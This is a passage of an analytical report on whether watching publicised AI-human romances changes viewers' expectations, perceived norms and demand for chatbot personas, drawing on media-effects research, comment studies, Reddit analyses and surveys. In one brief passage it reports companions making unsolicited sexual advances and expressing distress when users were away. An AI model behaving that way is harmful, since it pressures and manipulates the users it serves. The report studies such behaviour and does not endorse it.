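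Kearney and Levine were responding to the economists David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner, who had reproduced all their results but disputed the interpretation. The critics used a placebo test, which repeats the analysis as if the show had begun earlier. The show cannot have caused an effect at that earlier date, so finding one suggests that the trends were already different. Some of the critics' tests found such effects, but Kearney and Levine's own test, which used a start date in early 2008, did not. They accepted that the trends had diverged in the mid-2000s, but thought those years were too far back to be a fair comparison.

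The critics also allowed each television market to follow its own curved trend. The table shows the estimated percentage change in teenage births per additional ratings point for *16 and Pregnant*, with and without these trends.

| Years of data | Original method | With a curved trend for each market |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| 2003–2011 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| 2001–2012 | −3.7 | −0.8, not statistically significant |
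| 1999–2013 | −3.6 | −1.4 |

Kearney and Levine emphasised that the effect remained significant in three of the four periods, while the critics focused on the one in which it did not. Allowing for curved trends reduces the estimate by a third in the original period and by about four-fifths in the 2001–2012 data. Births clearly fell faster where MTV was popular, but how much of the fall one attributes to the show depends heavily on how one models the years before it.

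In 2018 the critics added that trends had differed among black and Hispanic teenagers even shortly before the show began. In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine replied that trends among white teenagers looked parallel and that births had fallen significantly in that group. The critics found it odd that the effect was clearest among white teenagers, who were less likely to watch. Kearney and Levine answered that one cannot tell from average viewing how many girls were close enough to a decision for the show to influence it. When the critics gave each market its own straight-line trend, the effect among white teenagers was also no longer significant. Kearney and Levine objected that this removed most of the variation needed to detect any effect, but conceded that their case would be stronger if the result had remained significant in every such test.

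There is less evidence about how the programme might have changed viewers' minds. Kearney and Levine reported more online searches and tweets about birth control and abortion, including tweets from people who said that watching had made them want to use birth control. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, found that the association disappeared or became negative when they included periods without new episodes, and that it depended on giving more weight to times when people tweeted more overall. Kearney and Levine had already called this part of their work secondary and suggestive. The tweets are evidence that some viewers thought the programme had affected them, but not that it affected enough people to change the birth rate.

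### Why surveys of viewers are not enough

Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but frequent viewers may have differed from other people before they started watching, which is also a weakness of the cultivation studies. Schiappa and colleagues surveyed students about *Will & Grace*, a sitcom with gay characters, and found that those who watched it more often were less prejudiced against gay men, especially if they had few or no gay acquaintances. The programme may have made them more tolerant, but prejudiced students may also have avoided it. PBS reported that a critic of Kearney and Levine cited a study in which heavy viewers of *16 and Pregnant* and *Teen Mom* had unrealistic views of teenage pregnancy. Girls who already had unrealistic views may have found these shows more appealing.

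Surveying the same people twice would help researchers see whether viewing came before a change in opinion, but it would not prove that viewing caused the change. Loneliness, for example, might lead a woman to start watching videos of human–AI couples in March and to approve of AI romance in April. Social media makes the problem worse because recommendation systems show people more of what they already like. A small initial interest can then lead to a lot of viewing, and researchers could easily mistake that interest for an effect of the videos.

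However, self-selection does not fully explain the findings on prejudice, because the meta-analysis found stronger effects in experiments than in surveys. If the association existed only because tolerant people choose tolerant programmes, it should have disappeared when researchers chose the programmes. The effects may be larger in experiments partly because researchers select suitable material and question people soon after they watch it, so experiments could overstate the effect of ordinary viewing.

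### What carries over to AI couples

The best-supported prediction is that people who watch several likeable men and women with AI partners will think somewhat better of such people, at least for a short time. Researchers would have to change their questions to test this, because a prejudice scale measures whether people find a practice wrong or disgusting. Many people who object to AI romance may feel sorry for Sarah or think that a company is exploiting her. Her videos could reduce their contempt but leave that concern unchanged, or even increase it.

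None of the experiments measured what people expect of a technology, but the list of traits from the *Queer Eye* study would be easy to adapt. People could rate both Sinclair and chatbots in general on how affectionate, reliable or assertive they are, before and after watching Sarah's videos. If viewers changed only their ratings of Sinclair, they would be treating him as an exception. If they also expected more affection from the chatbot on their own phone, the videos would have changed their expectations as link 1 requires.

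In Rwanda, norms changed more than personal beliefs, but the same may not be true of people who watch AI couples. Paluck's participants already knew a great deal about violence and trauma. Of the 480, 69% had lost at least one relative in 1994, and many rejected the programme's message that violence does not come suddenly, because it contradicted their memories. Most people who watch AI couples have no such experience to compare with the videos, so their personal beliefs about what chatbots can do, or what kind of person dates one, may change more easily.

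Perceived norms may change less among TikTok viewers than among the Rwandan listeners. The Rwandans heard their neighbours react to the drama, whereas someone watching TikTok alone sees comments from strangers. She may decide that people online accept AI romance and still expect her colleagues to laugh at it. Researchers should ask viewers separately about people online and people they know, because a question only about what "most people" think would miss this difference.

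This evidence is least informative about link 2, the demand for a persona. A straight student who becomes less prejudiced against gay men does not usually start wanting a same-sex relationship. The research on *16 and Pregnant* did examine whether viewers imitated what they saw, and its disputed estimate is that the show reduced teenage births. A series that showed people becoming unhappy with their AI partners might also put viewers off. But trying a companion app has much smaller consequences than pregnancy, because a viewer can delete it after ten minutes. Even a discouraging series might therefore leave some people curious enough to try one.

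Researchers could apply Kearney and Levine's method to SBS's dating show *My AI Partner: Strange Love*, using the network's earlier popularity in each part of South Korea to predict the show's viewership there. They would then compare how many people in each area signed up for companion apps. They would probably face the same dispute over trends. Companion apps are recent, so there are few years of data from before the show, and their use may be growing faster in some areas for reasons unrelated to television, such as having more young residents.

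A randomised experiment would avoid this problem, and Paluck's use of a second soap opera suggests a good control. While one group watched AI couples, the control group should watch equally engaging videos of human couples, because if it watched nothing, any difference might come from seeing romance of any kind. Researchers could then offer everyone a free chatbot with a choice of personas and record which ones people chose, as Paluck recorded what people did with the stereo.

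## What people write about AI romance in public

Unlike the Rwandan listeners, people who watch an AI couple on social media mostly see strangers' reactions, usually just below the video. Researchers have collected thousands of these comments, along with posts by people who have AI partners, mostly to learn what the public thinks or how users live with their companions. Public writing is a weak guide to either, because few people write and platforms influence whose words others see. It is better evidence of what spectators read, which matters for link 1 of the feedback claim because spectators may use it to judge how common AI romance is and who approves of it.

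### Strangers' comments

*Detecting “Ripples” of AI-Human Interaction*, a preprint from China, compares 899 comments, collected through September 2025, on three cases. The researchers wanted to know how reactions change with social distance, meaning how close people feel to those involved. They expected people to feel less for a couple the more distant they felt from it.

The researchers used 433 comments from the discussion site Douban to represent people with direct experience. A user there had asked whether AI amplifies the way people already see themselves, and many commenters described their own conversations with chatbots. For people one step away, the researchers used 230 replies to a man on the question-and-answer site Zhihu whose girlfriend had left him for an AI and announced her new relationship online. The other 236 comments, which represented the distant public, were about a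 programme in which a professor of the philosophy of technology interviewed several women with AI partners.

The researchers used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same comments. On Douban, the words included "analysis", "emotion" and "psychologist", and people argued about whether a chatbot that flatters its users can give them useful support. On Zhihu, words such as "breakup", "girlfriend" and "value" were common. Many people advised the man to pay more attention to his girlfriend's emotional needs, and some made fun of him. Comments on the programme contained words such as "definition", "love", "choose" and "consciousness", as people debated whether a relationship with an AI counts as love. The discussion therefore shifted from personal experience to the definition of love as commenters became less personally connected to the couple.

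Distance from AI romance may have had little to do with these differences. There is only one case at each level of distance, and the commenters mostly responded to the content of the post or programme. The man on Zhihu asked for advice and got it, while a philosopher's programme about love attracted philosophical comments. The Douban post was mainly about emotional support, and its chief example was a woman who turned to ChatGPT after her psychotherapist rejected her. People also write differently on the two sites. The 230 Zhihu replies contained 3,580 different words, compared with 1,599 in the 433 Douban comments, so the replies were probably much longer. The researchers also did not determine how close each commenter was to AI romance, and some who wrote about the programme may have had AI partners themselves.

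They then used a language model to label the main emotion in each comment. The table gives the percentage of comments with each of three labels.

| Emotion | Douban post | Zhihu question | Interview programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 10.2 | 12.6 | 23.3 |
| Anger | 14.8 | 21.3 | 9.7 |
| Disgust | 14.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

The researchers concluded that the distant public had reacted strongly, in a collective defence of human dignity, but their own figures don't fit this well. People commenting on the programme showed the most joy and the least anger and disgust, and their more positive comments tended to get more likes. These commenters may simply have enjoyed the discussion. Anger and sadness were most common on Zhihu, where a man had just lost his girlfriend, so readers may mind AI romance more when they can see someone it has hurt.

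These labels may also be unreliable because some people on Zhihu were sarcastic. *Instagram Reactions to a Virtual Dining Companion* (Fong, Niewiadomski and Igras-Cybulska, 2025) shows how much difference sarcasm can make. The study examines comments on a clip of a man wearing a mixed-reality headset in a sushi restaurant. He chats to a companion nobody else can see and pretends to feed her with chopsticks, and the caption introduces her as his virtual girlfriend. One researcher sorted 719 comments into 25 themes, which could overlap. Of these comments, 549 (76%) expressed some disapproval and 149 (21%) some approval.

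VADER, a popular program that scores the emotional tone of text, rated 72% of the same comments as neutral. It rated only 101 of the 549 disapproving comments as negative and 387 as neutral, so it must have rated the other 61 as positive. Those 61 made up more than half of all its positive ratings and included "Finally a girl who won't leave you". A newer language model trained on social media posts made similar mistakes. One person, an American millennial, sorted the comments. Someone else might have classified some of them differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

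About 80% of the disapproving comments criticized the man, and the rest the technology. People who read them learn a lot about how strangers treat a man who takes a virtual girlfriend to dinner, but almost nothing about what the virtual girlfriend can do. The comments are therefore more likely to change what readers think other people approve of (perceived injunctive norms) than what they expect of chatbots. The clip also doesn't show whether the man was talking to a chatbot or just pretending.

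Even the approval was lukewarm. Its most common theme, in 105 comments, was that people should live and let live, while only 20 comments expressed jealousy. Fong and colleagues suspect that public mockery hides some private curiosity. That is plausible, but the comments can't confirm it, and only 19 expressed even vague interest. Jokes about a girlfriend who won't nag or leave hint at a desired persona. But 76 comments expressed resentment about women or dating, and their writers may have wanted to complain about women more than they wanted a virtual girlfriend.

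### The rules for couples

Commenters can be just as hard on human couples. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Viral videos about private moments may affect offline relationships* describes Emily Mendelson's study of a TikTok video from September 2021. A student named Lauren had filmed her surprise visit to her boyfriend, Robbie, at his college. He was sitting on a couch with three women and was slow to get up and hug her. Thousands of viewers decided he was cheating, and some urged Lauren to leave him.

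Mendelson examined the top 100 comments and the three most popular response videos by other users. Some of these videos showed people reacting to a surprise visit with proper excitement, and others parodied unfaithful partners getting caught. She concluded that viewers were enforcing a script for how a boyfriend should behave.

Some of the scorn for AI couples may therefore be what any couple would face for breaking social norms in public. Fong and colleagues had no comparison video of a man dining with a human girlfriend, or alone without a headset, so they could not tell how much of the disapproval was specific to the virtual partner. The clip's caption may have increased the disapproval, since people who read the word "girlfriend" are likely to judge the man by the rules for couples.

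Mendelson also argued that TikTok users who go viral adapt their content to what audiences expect and enjoy. Lauren and Robbie, for example, sold "couch guy" T-shirts. An AI couple could adapt more thoroughly. Robbie could not redo his reaction, but if viewers complained that Sinclair was cold, Sarah could change his instructions before the next video. Audiences could then influence a persona without any company responding to them, which would skip a step in the feedback claim. Researchers could test this by comparing the comments on one video with the companion's behaviour in the next.

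Reddit has forums for mocking AI couples, such as r/cogsuckers. There appears to be no published research on r/cogsuckers, so it is unclear whether its readers become more hostile, more curious or both. The closest evidence comes from *My Boyfriend is AI*, the analysis of the community that Ayrin founded. In about 29 of the posts (1.9%), members said they had found the community through other parts of Reddit, often through hostile posts. One member found it through a hateful post in a ChatGPT forum and was relieved to find "people like me".

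Mockery can therefore lead people to the thing it mocks, which is consistent with Bandura's theory. But this member already identified with the people in the community, so the hateful post helped the member find them but did not create the interest. Researchers could look for stronger evidence by checking Reddit's public records for people who first comment in a mocking forum and later post in a companion forum, though they would miss anyone who only reads.

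### Posts about having an AI partner

Someone who searches for AI romance on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform similar to Instagram, will find relatively few love stories. For *My Dataset of Love*, researchers collected 1,766 posts with hashtags such as "AI boyfriend" and "human-AI romance", then kept the 1,037 relevant ones with more than 20 likes. Of these, 593 discussed or promoted particular apps, 275 gave opinions, 81 explained how to set up an AI lover, and only 59 described the writer's own experience.

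The personal stories were by far the most popular, averaging 2,199 likes and 267 comments each. Users were more likely to save the guides and the posts about apps, which may mean they intended to try them. A save is a better sign of demand than a like, but still a weak one, because people also save things they never look at again. In many of the comments under these posts, users asked for prompts or asked where to download an app.

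A few popular stories may matter more than hundreds of promotions. The researchers also interviewed 12 people with AI partners, and eight said they first became curious because of a sensational post about Lisa Li, the student who had turned ChatGPT into a boyfriend. Only two had started after seeing an app's promotional content. Like the other interview studies of users, this one left out people who had read about Lisa but had not started a relationship with an AI.

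Comments on the opinion posts had an average score of 0.49, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and comments on the personal stories averaged 0.53. The scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.33, so averages near the midpoint don't mean that people were indifferent. A group in which 54% of comments were neutral, 23% fully positive and 23% fully negative would produce about the same average and spread. The researchers took more care over irony than most, asking a language model to flag sarcasm and checking the flagged comments themselves. However, they left out comments of fewer than 15 characters, which removed almost two-thirds of the total. Fifteen characters can make a whole sentence in Chinese, so they probably lost many short jeers and compliments.

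Three studies of Reddit give very different impressions of what people with AI partners write about. *My Boyfriend is AI* covers top-ranked posts from one community. *Technically Love* covers posts in which people disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI, drawn from 24 communities. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, August 2026) covers posts found by searching eight groups of companion forums for 21 words and phrases, such as "soulmate", "my Replika" and "feels like".

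| Study | Posts | Largest category | Mainly about romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My Boyfriend is AI* | 1,506 | Pictures of couples, 20% | 17% |
| *Technically Love* | 3,292 | Technical problems, 31% | 6% |
| Fabes | 5,504 | Technical matters, 32% | 8% |

The categories differ, since the 6% in *Technically Love* are openly affectionate posts and the 8% in Fabes are posts about the writer's own romance. But the main reason for the difference in results is probably where the posts came from. Ayrin's community is for people who consider themselves to be in a relationship. In *Technically Love*, 94% of the posts came from five communities about Replika and Character.AI, where people also go when an app stops working, and 26% of its posts were about company rules, especially filters on sexual content.

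The low figures for romance leave out some expressions of affection, because the researchers put each post in only one category and people often express love while complaining. *Technically Love* uses one such post as an example of a technical issue. The user complained that a Replika companion repeated herself and forgot things, but also called her "my wife" and wanted to make her more lifelike out of love for her.

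Fabes expected his search terms to favour posts about relationships, yet only 45% of the posts he found were about the writer's own relationship with a bot. He narrowed these to the 970 whose main topic was the relationship. Companionship accounted for 47% of them, romance for 46% and sexual content for 8%. Some forums ban explicit material and people may not want to discuss it with strangers, so a spectator might underestimate how many people use companions for sex.

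Of the 970 posts, 37% expressed positive feelings, 18% negative feelings and 26% a mixture. Fabes argues that people who were mainly defending themselves against stigma would hide their doubts, which makes the mixed posts hard to explain. This is reasonable, although people can admit doubts with less risk of stigma in a forum where everyone else has a companion too. He also acknowledges that people in unhappy AI romances may not post about them.

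Language models sorted much of the material in these studies, so the percentages are approximate. Fabes used three models from different companies and generally took the majority answer, but all three agreed on the main topic of only 49% of posts. *My Boyfriend is AI* used one model to measure benefits, harms and other details, and a second model agreed with it only moderately.

### What a regular reader would learn

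Forum readers may come to expect less of chatbots than people who watch polished clips. In *Technically Love*, a fifth of posts were about risky or unwanted behaviour by companions, which forgot users' names or wedding dates, made unsolicited sexual advances, or expressed distress when users were away. In Ayrin's community, 17% of posts were about coping with updates and loss. Someone who follows these discussions would know that a partner's personality can change overnight, which a creator's videos might never show. Watching AI romance could therefore raise or lower expectations depending on the format, and an experiment that used only videos would miss this difference.

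The mix of posts has also changed. In *Technically Love*, the odds that a post was openly affectionate fell by about 30% a year, while the odds that it was about company rules rose by 36%. The total number of posts grew from 7 in 2017 to 948 in 2024, so the number of affectionate posts may have risen even as their share fell. The figures also don't show whether individual users became less romantic or more critical, because 91% of the writers posted only once in the collection.

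Forum readers may also learn how to tell their own story. People who introduce themselves in Ayrin's community often say that they read it for a long time before posting, and they tend to stress that they never went looking for an AI partner. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 10.2% of posts described a relationship that began unintentionally, often while the person was using a chatbot for work or other tasks, compared with 6.5% that described a deliberate search. Many of these accounts are probably true, since most people start using ChatGPT for reasons other than romance. But newcomers may also have noticed that other members tell this kind of story and that it makes them seem less lonely or desperate. Researchers could test this by checking whether the story became more common as the community grew.

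### Who writes and whose words people see

Very few viewers comment. Lauren's video had more than 65 million views and 134,000 comments, or about one comment for every 485 views. The sushi clip had 922 comments and more than 65,000 likes. A like could mean that someone admired the man or found him ridiculous. Silent viewers may be kinder than those who comment, or less interested. Some may be tempted to try an AI partner but unwilling to say so where their friends could see.

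People who post about their own AI partners are also a self-selected group. In Ayrin's community, 25% of posts described a clear overall benefit from having a companion and 3% described clear overall harm. These percentages don't show how common benefits and harms are among users, because people who have given up their companions have little reason to stay and the community welcomes favourable accounts. One member blamed harassment for driving people out of such groups, which could leave those who are most committed or least bothered by insults.

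Platforms and moderators then affect which posts remain visible. Ayrin's community bans politics and discussion of whether AI is conscious, so readers can't tell from its posts how many members believe their partners have feelings. Reddit gave the researchers only the top-ranked posts. On Xiaohongshu, the researchers could see no more than 220 posts at a time, and they used four accounts to reduce any one account's influence on what appeared.

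A sample of popular posts may accurately show what spectators encounter, even though it is a poor measure of public opinion. For research on perceived norms, the top 100 comments under a video are more useful than 100 random ones, because hardly anyone scrolls through thousands of comments. But platforms can show different people different things. A researcher's new account may not receive the posts that reached Ayrin, and one person can see mostly admiring posts about a couple while another sees mostly hostile ones.

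None of these studies measured what the same spectators believed before and after reading, so they can't show whether someone who reads the comments on the sushi clip concludes that three-quarters of people disapprove, or only that Instagram users are rude. Researchers could test this by showing people the clip with jeering comments, admiring comments or none, and asking them before and after how many people they think approve of AI romance.

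## What users and the wider public say when asked

Comments show what spectators read, but researchers have to ask spectators what they made of it. Researchers have now interviewed dozens of people with AI partners, many of whom had first watched someone else's AI relationship, and pollsters have asked thousands of other people whether they have tried AI romance. The interviews mostly bear on link 1 of the feedback claim, in which watching changes expectations and perceived norms. The surveys' estimates of how common AI romance is differ too much to show whether viewers' guesses are accurate.

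### How people came to AI companions

*The AI Amplifier Effect* reports interviews with 30 people who had AI partners. Of these, 21 mentioned Lisa Li, the student who showed her ChatGPT boyfriend to a large Chinese audience, and five said that friends had recommended a platform. Influencers came up less in other interview studies. Chen and Hiniker report that three of their 16 participants found AI companions through TikTok or YouTube, while others talked about loneliness, family quarrels or exams. None of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had set out to find a romance, and several had been using a chatbot for job applications or creative writing.

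Recruitment probably explains much of these differences. The researchers who heard so much about Lisa had looked for participants on Xiaohongshu, where her posts had drawn a community together, and accepted only people who had written at least ten posts or comments there about an AI partner. Almost anyone that active would have known of her, and participants could mention her without having started because of her. Lee and colleagues found their participants through companion forums and TikTok. Most lived in North America or Europe, and more than half were between 35 and 44.

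Some people also changed an existing companion after seeing what others had done. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* had left a violent boyfriend and missed him. She was reluctant to give her AI his jealous, controlling personality, but did so after friends on social media wrote that an AI could be "tamed". She later gradually reshaped it into a partner who guided and encouraged her. Her friends' posts had changed what she thought a chatbot could become, and she chose a persona accordingly. This is one of the few accounts that connect link 1 to link 2, the demand for a particular persona, although the personality came from her former boyfriend.

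The persona someone ends up with can also be a poor guide to what she wanted. The 21-year-old woman who found Character.AI through TikTok told Chen and Hiniker that another user had based her companion on a character from a book. She had not read the book, and his possessiveness unpleasantly surprised her. She said that she would never date such a man and hoped that companies would filter what their bots said. A company would therefore be wrong to count her long days of chatting as demand for possessive boyfriends.

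Forums seem to have taught people more about how to steer their companions than about what to want from them. Lee and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with AI companions, who reported putting more effort into steering them after joining communities that shared ways to do it. They wrote instructions, kept documents about the relationship and moved companions to another company's model. This is modest evidence for link 4, in which users copy a persona or force it by jailbreaking, but most of these people were trying to keep a companion they already had. One interviewee refused to use jailbreaks because it would be "like trying to hack it".

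### Being watched

Publicity brought some of these people in, but it also exposed them to abuse. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users from eight Reddit communities in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. One participant posted a screenshot of a companion conversation for the first time and deleted it within two hours because strangers were calling the participant psychotic. The same person received death threats, rape threats and threats to publish personal details. Someone published the details of a woman in the participant's Discord group, and she got harassing letters in the post.

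The participant thought the attackers disliked seeing neurodivergent women express their sexuality in public. That may be true of some attackers, but the man who dined with a virtual girlfriend in the sushi clip also drew mostly disapproving comments. Another participant, a therapist, was called "double-crazy" by their own support group, and another was careful about whom to tell, especially in queer and progressive circles.

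People who use AI companions often meet both approval and disapproval. A 20-year-old man told Chen and Hiniker that many of his friends were artists who strongly opposed AI, so he lied about using it. But his family would tell him to use his companion app when he had an autistic meltdown.

Many participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* hid their relationships from friends and family for fear of seeming delusional, and found support from other users instead. One woman began by posting songs and mock advertisements she made with her AI on WeChat and QQ, where her old friends could see them. Their encouragement gave her the confidence to comment on Xiaohongshu, where she made friends. She said that users' support for one another made them care less about what other people thought. Another participant, who was married, used her experience to help users who had become too absorbed in their AI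 partners. A sympathetic audience can therefore restrain people as well as encourage them.

So visibility reassures some people and shames others into secrecy, depending largely on who is watching. In these interviews, shame affected what people admitted more than what they did. Seven of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had broken up with a companion, and five of the seven had gone back. Most who explained why they had drifted away mentioned lost memories, the end of exams or the limits of a partner without a body. The man with the artist friends did stop because he was ashamed, but he returned because he was lonely. This fits the idea that perceived norms matter less for something people can do in private, although the study could not include anyone whom mockery had deterred from starting.

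Secrecy also changes what spectators see. As public interest grew, the people Lee and colleagues interviewed came to prefer private or invitation-only groups, where strangers were less likely to harass them. Some who had suggested in the public forums that a companion might be more than a machine said other members had called them mentally ill. When such people leave, newcomers to the public forums get a different impression of the community, even if nobody's relationship has changed.

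Users may find it harder to hide their relationships if companions get visible bodies. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 users, five of them in romantic relationships, to imagine their companions appearing around them through mixed-reality glasses. Participants also considered whether the companion should be visible only to them, also to people who had agreed to see it, or to anyone nearby. A user who chose the last option would be putting the relationship on display, even if she didn't intend to. The researchers concluded that a visible companion could turn a private relationship into one that other people recognise and judge.

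### One in five Americans?

The New York Times has reported that at least one in five Americans say they have had romantic interactions with a chatbot. The figure probably comes from *Counterfeit Connections*, the Institute for Family Studies' summary of a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults. In that survey, 19% said they had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. Someone who had tried such an app briefly as a joke could truthfully say yes. "Romantic interactions" suggests more emotional involvement than that, and "at least one in five" overstates a figure just below 20%.

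The 19% may also be too high for American adults as a whole, because the researchers deliberately recruited an extra 1,000 people aged 18 to 30. In this age group, 31% of men and 23% of women had chatted with a simulated partner, compared with 15% of older men and 10% of older women. If each group had equal numbers of men and women, the averages would be 27% for younger adults and 12.5% for older ones. An overall figure of 19% then requires about 45% of the sample to be young:

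0.45 × 27% + 0.55 × 12.5% = 19%

Only about a fifth of American adults are that young. Using their true share gives 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 12.5%, or about 15%, so it seems the researchers did not correct the published total for the extra young people. About one in seven would be a better summary, though it still includes everyone who had tried such an app once.

Two other surveys asked about different things. *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* reports a survey of 2,000 adults by Talker Research, a commercial pollster. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a survey of 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 by the Institute for Family Studies and Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute. The table lists their results alongside the 19% and the figure from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center.

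| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, US adults | Ever chatting with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner | 19% |
| Talker Research, US adults | A flirty or romantic conversation with a chatbot | 11% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, US adults online | Romantic chat in the past six months | 2.4% |
| Utah Policy, US adults aged 18 to 30 with a human partner | Regular contact with a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner | 15% |

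Differences in period and wording explain some of the spread, but they can't easily explain the gap between the last two rows. About 37% of online adults under 50 were social or emotional users in the Elon survey, and 10% of such users aged 18 to 44 reported romantic chat, so the rate among younger adults was roughly 4%. Oddly, young people who already had a partner reported doing something similar regularly at nearly four times that rate.

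The Elon figure may be too low. Respondents picked from a list of 11 uses, and someone acting out a love story with a character could have ticked "roleplay scenarios", which 17% did, without ticking "romantic chat". Careless answers may inflate the higher figures. If 2% of people have done something but one respondent in 20 answers yes or no at random, the survey result will be 4.4%. Bad answers can be very common when anyone can join an online survey for a reward. Lee and colleagues received 502 responses to such a survey and judged only 43 good enough to analyse. Professional pollsters have better controls, but even a few careless answers can distort their estimates of rare behaviour.

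Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots* points out that respondents also decide for themselves what counts as romantic. It compares an informal poll by the company Vantage Point with a finding from the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute that 16% of adults had interacted with AI as a romantic companion. Leodex's *Half of Young Adults Hide AI Romantic Companion Use From Partners* cites a survey by Gallup and Harvard Business Review, which found that about one in ten people aged 18 to 28 used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend at least monthly.

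The surveys agree more on who is most likely to try AI romance. Younger people report it more often than older people, and men more often than women. In the Talker Research survey, 15% of men and 8% of women reported it. In the Elon survey, 11% of men and 6% of women among social and emotional users did. Yet Ayrin, Lisa and Sarah are all women, as were 11 of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed. Spectators who judge from the best-known couples may picture the typical user as a woman with an AI boyfriend and overlook many male users.

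### Approval, cheating and secrets

Most Americans seem not to want an AI partner themselves. In YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025), 81% of 5,484 adults gave the same answer, almost certainly the firmest no, when asked whether they could ever have such a relationship with a chatbot. They don't necessarily disapprove of people who do. The Institute for Family Studies reports that one in four young adults think AI girlfriends and boyfriends could replace real-life romance, though some of them may dread that prospect.

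In a Talker Research poll that asked more directly about right and wrong, 24% of Americans considered flirting with an AI a form of cheating, as did 36% of Generation Z. Generation Z was also the most likely to have flirted with an AI, at 27%. The young people who object and those who flirt may be different people, or some may be doing what they would object to in a partner. Either way, AI romance can become more common in a group without becoming more acceptable to it. This is a single commercial poll, and the 76% who did not call flirting cheating may still have disliked it.

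People with human partners often keep quiet about AI ones. Deseret News (2026) began its report on the survey of young adults by saying that one in seven of those with partners had a "secret" attachment to a chatbot, but then said that most of these people kept at least some part of it secret. Leodex's headline says half hide their use. The exact wording matters because hiding a few explicit messages is very different from hiding the whole relationship. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* suggests that people may hide it because they are embarrassed, worry about their partner's reaction or find the companion hard to explain.

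People who agree to interviews appear to be more open. Five participants in Lee and colleagues' study reported having a human partner, and only one of them had not told their spouse about the AI. One man's wife liked how happy his companion made him, while another participant's husband had once asked for the AI relationship to stop. A parent in the study told their adult children that the AI was for business. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* thought that having a human partner as well would be disrespectful to the AI.

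Almost all these figures are American. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey across the United Kingdom and the United States in which 71% of adults had some experience with AI companions or chatbots, but this figure combines the two countries and includes people who had never used a chatbot for company. The Chinese interviewees often compared their relationships to otome games, in which players, usually women, romance fictional men. This gave them a familiar way to explain an AI partner, but many still hid theirs. To find out whether Chinese audiences are more accepting than American ones, pollsters would need to ask both the same question.

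### Few conversations, many people

Companies can count conversations instead of relying on what people remember or admit. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025 that companionship and role-play made up small shares of conversations with their chatbots. These results don't necessarily contradict the surveys, because a small share of conversations can come from a large share of people.

Suppose 1,000 people each have 120 conversations with a chatbot over six months, or 120,000 in total. Among them, 910 never try romance, 85 try it twice, and five have a regular AI partner. These numbers are invented, except that the 9% who try romance matches the share among social and emotional users in the Elon survey.

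| Group | People | Romantic conversations each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try it | 910 | 0 | 0 |
| Try it twice | 85 | 2 | 170 |
| Have a regular AI partner | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 470 |

Although 9% of the people have had a romantic conversation, only 470 of the 120,000 conversations, or 0.4%, are romantic. The share of conversations is smaller because the 90 people who try romance average 5.2 romantic conversations out of 120, or 4.4%. Multiplying 4.4% by 9% gives 0.4%.

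Counting conversations also does not measure how long they last. If the five regular partners exchange 100 messages in each romantic conversation, while every other conversation has five messages, romance accounts for about 5% of all messages. Some real users write far more. One participant in *The AI Amplifier Effect* had a conversation history of more than five million words. Data from a general assistant also leave out what people do on Replika or Character.AI.

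A spectator wondering whether AI romance is common probably wants to know what share of people engage in it. A company deciding whether to support a persona (link 3) may care more about the number of messages, which cost money to generate, or about how many of those five regulars pay. So a behaviour that looks widespread to the public could look negligible to the company.

### What people think others do

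None of these figures measures perceived norms. The Wheatley Institute's *Counterfeit Connections* states that people use romantic companion apps "much more than most people might believe". In Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines*, Brian Willoughby, one of the researchers, makes a similar comment about AI romance and sexualised AI images. Both claims concern a perceived descriptive norm, meaning how common people think a behaviour is, but neither comes with a figure for what people believe. After months of headlines about one in five Americans, many people may now overestimate how common the behaviour is.

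The Elon survey came closer. One of its 80 questions was about how many people would have important, friendly relationships with AI in the future, but only social and emotional users answered it, and it concerned friendship rather than romance. Talker Research found that 44% of Americans expected people to form genuine emotional relationships with AI in the future. These forecasts are useful because people may respond to where a norm is heading, but they don't measure whether people think their neighbours have AI partners now. The Elon survey also had no questions about what other people approve of, so it could not have detected the effect that mocking videos had on the 21-year-old.

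In one much-quoted survey, the Center for Democracy and Technology asked students about themselves and people they knew in a single question. About one in five American high school students said in 2025 that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI, according to Chen and Hiniker. That result could occur even if very few students had had such a relationship. If 1% of students had had one, and each student knew 20 others well enough to hear about it, the chance that at least one of the 21 had had one would be 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%. A single student who told 20 others could also account for 20 of the yes answers. The Center could have used separate questions to measure how many students had had an AI romance and how many thought they knew someone who had.

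## Two entertainment audiences: a Korean dating show and an AI livestreamer

Two entertainment audiences give some idea of what people want from a chatbot character they are watching, which surveys of how many people have tried AI romance don't show. Viewers of the South Korean dating show *My AI Partner: Strange Love* could only watch. Fans of Neuro-sama, an animated streamer run by a language model, can talk to her while she is on air and pay to get her attention. The show is mainly relevant to links 1 and 2 of the feedback claim, from watching to new expectations and from those expectations to demand for a persona. Neuro-sama's streams show what demand can look like when an audience doesn't have to wait for a company to act on it.

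### Partners made to order

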